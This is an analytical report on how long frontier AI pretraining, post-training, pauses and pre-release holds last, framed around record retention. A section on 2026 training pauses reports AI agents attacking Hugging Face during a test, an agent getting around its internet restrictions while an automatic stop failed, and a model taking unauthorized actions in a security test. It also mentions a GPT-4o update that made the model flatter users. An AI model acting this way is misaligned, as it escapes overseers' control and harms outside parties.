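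Vague reports about the end of a run can still be useful. On 24 March 2026, a news report said that OpenAI had recently finished pretraining a model code-named Spud. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a month later, and its president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that this was Spud. The report does not fit easily with the quiz. If OpenAI finished GPT-5.6's base model in late February, it did so at about the same time as it finished GPT-5.5's, or even earlier. OpenAI could have run both at once, but it seems more likely that GPT-5.6 continued training after the latest date its data covers.

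Company filings are more credible because false statements to investors can bring legal penalties. Anthropic made its share prospectus public on 26 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company had delayed pretraining of a new frontier base model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. The article also says that Anthropic "paused training", which would make the run longer if it had already begun. However, a November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the start as moved from November to January, so this was a late start, which changes a run's dates but not its length. Neither the article nor the essay says how long the run will take.

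### How far to trust each method

The ranking below is for estimating the length of a pretraining run that lasts about three months. The errors are rough judgments based on the cases above, because too few developers publish start and end dates for anyone to measure the errors properly.

| Rank | Method | Rough error | Basis for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Division with disclosed compute and hardware | 1 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B |
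| 2 | Leak that states a duration | 1 week if genuine, unknown if not | GPT-4 |
| 3 | Division with estimated compute and hardware | 5 to 11 weeks | Grok 3 |
| 4 | Dates from press reports | About 10 weeks | The 169-day window for Grok 3 |
| 5 | Division with compute inferred from benchmarks | 8 weeks too short to 17 too long, plus any error in the chip count | Epoch's test on models with known compute |
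| 6 | Knowledge cutoff | 15 weeks or more in the end date, with no estimate of length | Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-NeoX-20B |

The table omits filings because Anthropic's filing gives no duration to check. A filing that gave the first and last day of a run would go at the top of the table.

When setting a retention period, underestimating the length of a training run does more damage than overestimating it. If a regulator assumed 50 percent utilization for Grok 3, it would require records covering 81 days of pretraining. If the true figure was 30 percent, the run lasted 135 days, and the records would leave out nearly eight weeks.

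## Why a training run has an economically sensible maximum length

A regulator who cannot find out how long a particular run lasted can still estimate the longest run a developer would want. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), written for Epoch AI, explains why that length is limited. A developer that starts training today is largely committed to today's chips and methods, while a rival that starts in six months gets better ones. If the run is long enough, those improvements are worth more than the head start, and the developer would have done better to wait. The paper put that point at 14 to 15 months, and Epoch's 2025 estimate is just under nine months.

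### The best starting date

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum of money and must finish a model by a deadline, T. It spends all the money on chips on a starting date, S, and trains until the deadline, so the run lasts T − S. Chips keep improving, so a later start buys more computation per second for the same money. If the improvement compounds at a yearly rate g, the total computation by the deadline is proportional to

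total = (T − S) × e^(gS)

A later start shrinks the first factor and raises the second. Differentiating with respect to S gives

rate of change = e^(gS) × [g × (T − S) − 1]

The total peaks where the bracket equals zero, so

best length = T − S = 1/g

The maximum sensible length depends only on the rate of improvement, g, and not on the deadline. Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that chips double in performance per dollar every 2.46 years, which makes g 0.281 a year, or about 2.3 percent a month. Starting a two-year run a month late loses 4.2 percent of its computation, which is more than the better chips add, so the developer does better to start on time. For a four-year run, the same delay loses only 2.1 percent, so the developer does better to wait. The loss and the gain are equal when the run lasts 1/0.281 years, or about 3.6 years.

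Like chips, algorithms improve over time, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. Developers' budgets have also been growing. Each of the three has its own g, the natural logarithm of its yearly multiple, and the combined rate is their sum. For algorithms, Sevilla and colleagues used Hernandez and Brown's measurement of a 44-fold gain over seven years, about 1.7 times a year. For chips and budgets together, they used the growth of compute in large training runs, which had doubled every 6.3 months.

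| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 15 months |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips and algorithms, at Epoch's 2025 rates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

The article's summary still gives a limit of less than three months for developers that cannot upgrade their chips during a run. That figure comes from an arithmetic error that Epoch corrected in 2023, raising the limit for the case with all three improvements from 2.5 months to 6.5.

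### Growing budgets and the 2025 revision

In 2025 Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman updated the calculation for Epoch AI. They assumed that chips improve 1.35 times a year in performance per dollar and algorithms 3 times:

1 ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.715 years = 8.6 months

The confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about algorithmic progress, which Epoch allowed to range from 2 to 6 times a year. With chip progress held at 1.35 times a year, those two rates would give limits of 12.1 and 5.7 months.

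The revision leaves out growing budgets because Epoch thinks developers can now, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run. The original assumption was that the developer bought every chip on the first day, so a run that started early could not use next year's budget. If chips can be added later, the developer can spend next year's budget on the same chips on the same day, whether or not the run has begun.

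The derivative also shows this, where h is the yearly rate of improvement in chips, b is the growth rate of budgets and L is the length of the run. Moving the start later changes the computation from first-day chips in proportion to (h + b)L − 1. The corresponding change for chips added later is −bL, because some of them become part of the first-day purchase. The sum is hL − 1, which is zero when L = 1/h, so the best length is the same as it would be without budget growth. Chip improvement still affects the best length because money spent on the first day could have bought better chips later.

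Algorithms complicate this. In May 2026 Epoch added a case to the 2022 article in which chips can join during the run but the algorithm stays as it was on the first day. Most of the chips then arrive late, and an early start makes all of them run an old algorithm. With a for the rate of algorithmic progress and k for h + b, the best length solves

hL × (1 + a/k) + (ab/k²) × (e^(kL) − 1) = 1

At the 2022 rates, this equation gives 10.2 months, compared with 15 months if budgets are ignored. So ignoring budgets makes the limit too long if the algorithm stays fixed. With the 2025 rates for chips and algorithms and the 2022 rate for budgets, the same equation gives about 6.6 months instead of 8.6.

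### The cost of running too long

A developer loses little by training for somewhat longer or shorter than the best length, so the word "limit" suggests a sharper boundary than the formula supports. With the 2025 rates and a fixed budget, the computation available by the deadline, adjusted for better algorithms, varies with training length as follows.

| Length of run | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
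| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A developer that trained for a year would lose only 6 percent, and it might accept that if, for example, its chips arrived late or a customer wanted the model in the autumn. At 18 months the loss is hard to ignore. The calculation therefore gives reason to doubt that a competitive developer would plan a two-year run, but very little reason to rule out a run of 10 or 12 months.

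Developers often release a model when it is ready instead of working to a fixed deadline. The same limit applies if a developer wants a model of a certain strength as soon as possible. Suppose the job would take 24 months with today's chips and algorithms. If the developer waits almost nine months for better ones, the job takes only 8.6 months and finishes about 17 months from now. In general, a developer should put off any job that would take longer than 1/g and start any shorter one at once.

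Sevilla and colleagues defend the assumption differently. Many developers start runs at different times, and the most compute-intensive new model in any quarter will come from the developer whose training time was closest to the best length, even if no developer calculated that length. This defense applies only to the largest models of their day, and it is weaker when developers have very different budgets, because a rich developer can train for the wrong length and still produce the most compute-intensive model.

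### Run lengths since 2020

Epoch AI measured that frontier training runs grew longer by a factor of 1.4 a year after 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate is based on 38 language models, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. For notable models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI found slower growth, by a factor of 1.2 a year.

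The number of data points is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, a page in preview form, defines frontier models the same way and counts 42 since 2020, of which only 19 had estimates of both compute and duration. Since a model needs a compute estimate to rank among the five largest, it is unclear how the other analysis obtained 38 durations.

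The trend also depends heavily on its early years. In Epoch's table, GPT-3 took 15 days to train in 2020 and GPT-4 took 95 days in 2023, but Grok 3 took only 90 days in 2025. If run lengths had kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year after GPT-4, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days. The later durations are partly guesses, so this doesn't prove that growth stopped, but it is a reason not to extend the trend to 2027 with much confidence.

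The trend, which reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, implies that a typical frontier run took about five and a half months at the start of 2026 and more than seven and a half by the end. But Epoch's table has no entries from 2026, and without published start and end dates, nobody outside the companies can say whether their runs followed the trend. Frequent releases don't show that runs were short, because a developer can train several models at once or build several from one base model.

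If runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster. Epoch attributes about a third of past growth to longer runs, but the share may be smaller for the years since 2020. According to the preview page, compute grew by a factor of 4.8 a year in that period. Training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, which accounts for about a fifth of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

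### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress affects the limit more than any other factor, and it is also the factor researchers disagree about most. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Some estimates are below 3.

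Epoch AI's figure of threefold a year fits its study of 231 language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, and finds somewhat higher rates than earlier work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the rate could be tenfold or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

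The highest estimate of algorithmic progress, 60 times a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm have yielded only about 1.3 times a year since 2018, though its author admits to having no experience training language models.

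| Algorithmic progress per year | What the estimate covers | Best length, with chips at 1.35 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Core learning algorithm only | 21 months |
| 1.6 times | Fixed data and model size | 16 months |
| 3 times | Epoch's 2025 assumption | 8.6 months |
| 6 times | Higher estimate for modern models | 5.7 months |
| 10 times | Upper part of Epoch's range | 4.6 months |
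| 60 times | Catching up with earlier models | 2.7 months |

These estimates measure different things, and the limit depends only on how much a frontier developer gains by postponing its own run. The 60-fold rate is a poor guide to that gain. MIRI measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell in later models, and developers that are catching up can copy methods or train on the answers of stronger models, which a frontier developer cannot do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise found that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by factors of up to 8,000 over the period studied. At the frontier, most of the advance came from more compute.

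Even 3 times a year may be too high an estimate of what a developer gains by waiting, because the developer gets only what researchers invent in the meantime. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the value of some inventions grows with the size of the training run. The move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which current language models use, accounted for 72 percent of the measured gains at 2023 scale, in logarithmic terms. The transformer's advantage grew as developers used more compute, and a statistical study could count that growth as new algorithmic progress although nobody had invented anything.

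Epoch suggests that data quality may explain most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. A developer also does not have to postpone a run to benefit from better data, because it can add new data to a run already under way, as Meta did late in the pretraining of Llama 3. Excluding data and the effect of scale from the estimate of algorithmic progress would bring the relevant rate closer to Gundlach's 1.6 than to 6, and the limit closer to a year, or more, than to six months.

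Progress can also come in sudden jumps that don't show in average yearly rates. In September 2026 the AI company Magic claimed in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. If a rival achieved such a gain during a developer's 8.6-month run, the rival could reproduce the result on the same number of chips in under six days. A developer that fears this has a reason to keep runs short, whatever the average rate of progress. Sevilla and colleagues argued that uncertainty in general favors shorter runs, and therefore considered their own limits on run length too high.

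### A test against real training runs

In 2023 a student in a mentorship program run by Epoch researchers and the Harvard AI Safety Team compared the calculation with data on past runs. The student could use only 95 of 746 runs, mainly because the others had no recorded length. The longest lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeded the strictest of the four limits tested (5.4 months) but not the other three (9.1 months, 10 months and 3.6 years). The limits of 5.4 and 10 months used a newer rate of algorithmic progress than the 2022 article. That rate matches an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu, listed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test halves every 9 months.

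The calculation would come out worse with Epoch's current table. The student dated the six-month run to 2019, but the table lists no run of that length from that year. It does list OpenAI Five, at 296 days (9.7 months), which also exceeds the 9.1-month limit and is about a week short of the 10-month one.

The student objected mainly to the reasoning behind the limits. If developers timed their runs to get the best chips for their money, they would use recent chips, but the chips they used were on average 2.5 years out of date and gave about half the performance per dollar of the best available. Among runs from the same year, the longer ones should also have used less efficient chips because they had to start earlier. The student found this pattern only in 2016, a year with four runs in the data. Members of the research group EleutherAI said progress was too hard to predict for anyone to plan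 around it this way.

New chips also come out only every year or two, so a developer that delays a three-month run usually gets the same chips. Sevilla and colleagues accepted that progress comes in steps but thought this would change the best length by only a few months. Between chip generations, only algorithms would improve, and the limit at the 2025 rate would be 10.9 months.

The test counted the full purchase price of the chips as a cost of each run, which made short runs look wasteful. This weakens its further finding that longer runs produced much more computation per dollar, which the student took as a sign that developers could have done better by training for longer. Companies use their chips for many other things. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of spending on research compute at each of three companies it studied. Sharing chips between projects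 makes short runs on large clusters cheaper than the formula assumes, so the best length is shorter, but the upper limit still holds.

The test also provides little evidence about the largest runs. The student checked separately whether runs above 10²⁰ FLOP fitted the theory better, but that cutoff is a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run probably thinks harder about chips than most developers in the sample did.

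The student was more than 95 percent confident that the calculation did not describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs. The upper limits were still plausible, and the student's own rough estimate for runs before 2030 was about six months. A member of Epoch agreed, replying that in practice developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The Epoch member still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

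A limit of one year is easier to defend than one of 8.6 months. It falls inside Epoch's interval, and a run that exceeds the best length by a few months is only slightly worse. The pressure to release early also explains why developers stop at three months when the formula gives an optimum of almost nine. But the fact that most runs are short only weakly supports this limit, because many other theories also predict short runs.

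### Conditions that would allow longer runs

A developer that can upgrade the algorithm during a run loses less by starting early. If upgrades were perfect, only chip improvements would limit the length of a run, and at their 2025 rate the best length would be 3.3 years. Real upgrades are far from perfect. OpenAI repeatedly changed the network and training settings of OpenAI Five during its long run, then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. The new version took 20 percent as much training and won 98 percent of its games against the old one. OpenAI could not have started with the final design, because it learned that design from the long run, but the comparison shows how much computation a developer can waste by continuing to upgrade an old network instead of starting again.

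New chips may have more memory or work fastest with a different number format, so a network designed for the old chips may use them poorly. The more a chip generation or an algorithm differs from the last, the stronger the case for training a new model from scratch. If the changes are small, a developer could keep improving one model for years, and it would then be hard to say when its training run had ended.

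Slower progress would raise the limit. If algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.3 a year, a 21-month run would make economic sense, and even a factor of 1.6 would allow a 16-month run. The limit depends on the progress a developer expects when it starts, so a company that believed research was stalling might plan a longer run even if it was wrong. In its preview page, Epoch AI treats one year as the practical maximum but accepts that developers could exceed it if they expected slower progress or slower growth in investment. It projects that frontier runs will reach a year around 2029, but the page gives two different 90 percent intervals for that date, 2026 to 2036 and February 2028 to November 2030.

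A shortage of chips does not by itself change the best length for a run, because the number of chips does not appear in the formula. A developer with half as many chips gets half as much computation from a run of any length. A shortage raises the limit only if waiting no longer brings better chips, and then only to 10.9 months at Epoch's 2025 rate of algorithmic progress.

Chip shortages could still tempt developers to train for longer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, about half the growth rate of frontier training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to put the computing power in place. That estimate applies mainly to a company's whole stock of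 chips, and the company could give a larger share of them to one run. Once it has no more chips to move, the obvious way to keep increasing compute is to train for longer. Past the best length, however, the developer would usually get a better model by the same date if it started later.

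## The length of post-training and of interruptions to training

The limits on run length apply mainly to pretraining. Post-training takes additional time, and published efforts have lasted from a few days to about two months. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training in 2026. The pauses with known dates lasted 11 days to two weeks, and others lasted longer.

### Why reinforcement learning is slow

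Fine-tuning works like pretraining on a much smaller dataset. All the text exists before the run starts, so the chips can process many examples at once, and the job usually takes hours or days.

In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own training data. At each step, one group of chips generates several attempts at each task in a batch, and a grader scores them. A second group of chips uses the scores to adjust the weights, then sends the new weights to the first group for the next step.

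A language model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. More chips allow more attempts at once but do little to speed up a single long one. If the longest attempt in each training step runs to 80,000 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second, that attempt takes 27 minutes, and 1,000 such steps take 18 and a half days, not counting grading. If the task is to write software, the grader may also have to run a long series of tests on every attempt.

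Developers can reduce the waiting by letting the generating chips keep working with slightly outdated weights while the other chips compute new ones. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, did this for its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. It used 20 machines to generate attempts and 8 to train on them, and the training machines still spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for data.

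Most of the chips in a reinforcement learning run do the same kind of work as chips that serve customers, so a detector that looks for pretraining's steady pattern of power use may miss much of the run.

Safety monitoring can slow the work further. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, though the amount varies widely. If the monitors had to share a fixed set of chips with a run whose speed is limited by generation, a 21-day run would take about 25 days.

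Post-training rarely needs the whole cluster, so a developer can start pretraining its next model on the remaining chips. Suppose the imaginary developer kept 500 of its 3,000 chips for the 53 days of post-training and gave the other 2,500 to a successor. By 31 July the successor would have received 3.18 million chip-hours, 44 percent of what the first model's pretraining used. Because the two models' training overlaps, adding their training times would overstate the time the developer spent. A log of times and serial numbers would record all 3,000 chips as busy throughout, so an auditor would need the fingerprints of the weights to divide the hours between the models.

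### Published lengths and chip-hours

In late 2024, post-training could take very little computation. For DeepSeek-V3, released that December, DeepSeek counted about 5,000 chip-hours of post-training out of a total of 2.79 million, or less than 0.2 percent. The full cluster could have done this in two and a half hours, although DeepSeek may have used fewer chips for longer. The count excludes the training of an early reasoning model whose outputs V3 was trained on.

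A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built from V3's base model and trained to reason at length before answering. In the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek reported 198 hours of training for R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, and 80 hours for R1, both on 512 H800 chips. Preparing fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours, 29 times as many as V3's post-training. Run one after the other, the two training jobs would still have taken less than 12 days.

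Later in 2025, developers reported longer efforts. The Chinese company MiniMax said the reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in November and extended the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by 21 days on 224 chips. It released the result as Olmo 3.1 in December, 22 days after the original, so the extra training filled almost the whole interval if it began after the first release. Prime Intellect, an American company, spent two months on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and experiments for INTELLECT-3, which it built from a base model by the Chinese developer Z.ai. It used 512 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory.

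| Model | Work covered | Chips | Length | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training | Not stated | Not stated | 5,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 512 | 8 days | 101,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Main training after R1-Zero | 512 | 3 days | 41,000 |
| MiniMax-M1 | Reinforcement learning | 512 | 3 weeks | 258,000 (calculated) |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Additional reinforcement learning only | 224 | 21 days | 113,000 (calculated) |
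| INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and experiments | 512 | 2 months | Up to 740,000 (calculated) |

The calculated figures assume that every chip ran the whole time, but the INTELLECT-3 team probably left some chips idle between experiments.

The change in post-training's share is clearest in DeepSeek's models. The share was under 0.2 percent for V3. The work on R1 used about 5 percent of V3's total chip-hours, and for V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek said its post-training budget exceeded 10 percent of the cost of pretraining. The share grew more than fiftyfold in a year. xAI claimed a larger share for Grok 4 in July 2025, when it said it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, but it gave no chip-hours.

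Post-training can use a larger share of compute without taking proportionally longer if the developer runs it on more chips. Ten percent of V3's pretraining would be about 266,000 chip-hours, which takes 22 days on 512 chips and five and a half on V3's full cluster of 2,048. Long attempts at a task limit how much time a developer can save by adding chips. That limit depends on the number of steps and the length of the tasks, which closed developers do not publish. OpenAI describes one 2026 run as its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run but does not say how many chips it would use or how long it would last.

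The published cases are also much smaller than the largest training efforts of 2026. They support allowing about two months for post-training, mainly because of INTELLECT-3, but they do not show that OpenAI or Anthropic finishes post-training in that time.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI then stopped inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Stopping inference also stops reinforcement learning in such runs, because the model can no longer generate attempts to learn from. Pretraining can continue because the model only predicts existing text.

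OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It announced the pause on 18 August, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates it to late July. The pause interrupted training already under way, including some for Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model.

Some interruptions lasted longer than two weeks. OpenAI checked each workload separately before letting it resume, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes that run as paused and then "restarted" on 28 August. The August announcement had called it "planned", so it is unclear whether OpenAI interrupted the run or postponed its start. If OpenAI stopped the run on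 the day it discovered the attack, the interruption lasted 39 days. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's post described a narrower pause, of higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. An environment is the set of tasks, tools and grading rules that a model trains in. A run that uses many environments can drop some and continue with the rest, so the pause may not have stopped or delayed every run.

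OpenAI's next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. An automatic stop did not work as expected, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI later widened the pause to its other most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

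OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Counting back 11 days gives 20 September, the day of the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause between then and its report on 25 September, so its other runs may have stopped for as little as six days. Its statement about 1 October mentions reinforcement learning and internal inference, so it is unclear whether OpenAI ever stopped pretraining.

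Anthropic only delayed the start of its next pretraining run, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the delay at six weeks or more and said that no security incident had prompted it.

| Interruption | Dates in 2026 | Length | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning on models for deployment | From late July | 2 weeks | Stopped runs in progress |
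| OpenAI, largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | At most 39 days if counted from 20 July | Unclear whether it stopped the run or delayed its start |
| Anthropic, higher-risk training environments | Disclosed 31 August | Several weeks | Interrupted part of the training in progress |
| OpenAI, most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days, possibly fewer for some runs | Stopped runs in progress, one of them permanently |
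| Anthropic, next pretraining run | November to January 2027 | At least 6 weeks | Delayed the start |

All these dates and lengths come from the companies. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's critique of Anthropic's delay, argues that outsiders cannot confirm the delay because nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Chip usage records would not solve that problem, since they show when a run began but not when the developer had planned to begin it. They could confirm a pause in a run already under way, because the same fingerprint of the weights would appear before and after the pause.

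### More calendar time for the same computation

Suppose MiniMax had paused M1's reinforcement learning for two weeks, as OpenAI did with its models, and then finished on the same 512 chips:

calendar days = chip-hours ÷ (chips × 24) + days paused = 258,048 ÷ 12,288 + 14 = 35

The run takes 35 days instead of 21 but uses the same number of chip-hours. An outsider who knew only the start and end dates and the number of chips would calculate 430,000 chip-hours, which is two-thirds too many. An outsider who instead divided the computation by the speed of the cluster would get the chip-hours right but date the start two weeks too late.

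A pause can therefore affect how long records must be kept, even though it adds nothing to the compute total. By the end of the run, the first records are 35 days old instead of 21, and the earlier pretraining records are also two weeks older than they would otherwise be. The operator should keep logging during the pause, because otherwise an auditor cannot tell whether no work was done or somebody deleted the entries.

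### When training ends

The imaginary developer's model went on general release on 29 September and received more training in December. If the December training moves the end of training from 31 July to December, the model was released before its training ended, and the hold before release is negative.

Olmo 3 is a real example of the same problem. The Allen Institute for AI released it, continued the same reinforcement learning for 21 more days, and named the result Olmo 3.1. Because a training run includes its pauses, Olmo 3 is a checkpoint partway through a run that ended with Olmo 3.1. But customers could use Olmo 3 as a finished model, and an audit of it would not need records of the later training.

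OpenAI seems to have been in a similar position with Astra. It had held back reinforcement learning runs for future versions of the model, and it restarted the large one on 28 August, days before it began releasing the first version. Not all training of Astra had ended by then, although training of the first version presumably had.

A regulator could treat general release as the end of training, since it is public and easy to date. Later updates would then fall outside the history, even one that gave a model a dangerous new ability. A model that never reaches the public, such as the one OpenAI abandoned after 20 September, would have no end date.

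If the latest update instead marks the end of training, then training has not ended as long as the developer keeps improving the model, and any duty that begins at the end of training does not take effect. Developers can also withdraw updates. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter its users. OpenAI restored an earlier version within days, so the model customers had in May was older than the one they had briefly used in April.

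A better answer is to treat each released set of weights as a separate version, whose end date is the moment of the last training step that changed those weights. Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 then have different end dates, though they share most of their training history. The abandoned OpenAI model also has an end date, and restoring an old version does not create a new end date. This rule also separates training from other changes to a product. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, which changed its weights, and also added classifiers, which are separate programs that check what the model is doing. Improving a classifier would not extend Astra's training, because it would not change Astra's weights.

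The drawback is that a company that ships small updates every week creates dozens of end dates a year, and an auditor has to find out which version was in use when something went wrong. Fingerprints make this practical if the developer records which weights it served to customers and when.

The early records are also older by the time of each later update. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and the update it withdrew came 347 days later, on 25 April 2025. On that day, a log that kept entries for 365 days would have reached back only to 18 days before the launch. An auditor investigating the update would have found no record of the pretraining in it unless OpenAI was still pretraining GPT-4o during those 18 days.

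## How long finished models are held before release

Training records get older while a developer holds a finished model before release. The imaginary developer finished training on 31 July and made its model generally available on 29 September, a hold of 60 days. Counting from an event other than the end of training would give a different number.

| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining to general release | 8 June to 29 September | 113 |
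| First internal deployment to general release | 6 July to 29 September | 85 |
| End of all training to general release (the hold) | 31 July to 29 September | 60 |
| Limited release to general release | 1 September to 29 September | 28 |

Confusing these intervals leads to errors. The 113 days already include 53 days of post-training, so adding post-training to them counts it twice. The 85 days include more than three weeks when staff were using a model still in training. The 28 days are almost no help in estimating the age of the records, because the developer could have held the model for a year before the first partner saw it.

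### Release gaps with public dates

Few developers publish enough dates to work out all four intervals. None of the rows below starts from a confirmed end of all training, so none shows exactly how long a model was held before release.

| Model | Starting event | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Announced 14 February 2019 | General, 5 November 2019 | 264 days |
| GPT-4 | Training reported finished, August 2022 | General, 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days |
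| GPT-5.5 | Pretraining reported finished, 24 March 2026 | Paying subscribers, 23 April 2026 | At least 30 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Selected partners, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | First internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | General, 9 June 2026 | 105 days, but probably between two versions |
| GPT-6 Astra | Some training still under way, late July 2026 | Release began early September 2026 | Perhaps a month or less |
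| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public date | OpenAI halted the rollout, 28 September 2026 | No release |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced while still in training, April 2025 | None | No release |

GPT-2 and GPT-4 have the longest gaps, and both are from an earlier period. In 2019, according to Tech Trenches, OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. It published the smallest of four versions with the announcement, two larger ones over the following months, and the largest in November. The 264-day gap runs from the partial release to the full one. OpenAI must have finished training the largest version before the announcement, so it held that version for more than 264 days.

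OpenAI reported in GPT-4's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and risks) that training finished in August 2022. The card also compares an early fine-tuned version with the version OpenAI launched, so some fine-tuning evidently continued after August. August is therefore a better date for the end of pretraining than for the end of all training, and the true hold was shorter than the 195 to 225 days in the table by an unknown amount.

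GPT-5.5 took much less time. OpenAI released it to paying subscribers on 23 April, 30 days after a news report of 24 March said the company had "recently" finished pretraining, so the gap between pretraining and release could be somewhat more than 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* reports that some NVIDIA employees had tested the model for several weeks before the release, so a usable version probably existed by early April. OpenAI either did most of the post-training in a few weeks or had started it on an earlier checkpoint. Software developers who wanted to build the model into their own products had to wait until OpenAI finished additional cybersecurity safeguards.

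The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is based on OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which began in late July and interrupted some of Astra's training. If one of the interrupted runs later resumed and contributed to the first version, that version was still in training in early August. OpenAI began releasing it in early September, so the hold would have been about a month at most. But if the interrupted runs were all for later versions, the hold could have been longer.

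Release dates alone don't show how long a model was held before release. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article that is a weak source for dates. That pace is consistent with holding each model for a week or for six months, because the models' training may have overlapped.

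### Claude Mythos Preview and the June release

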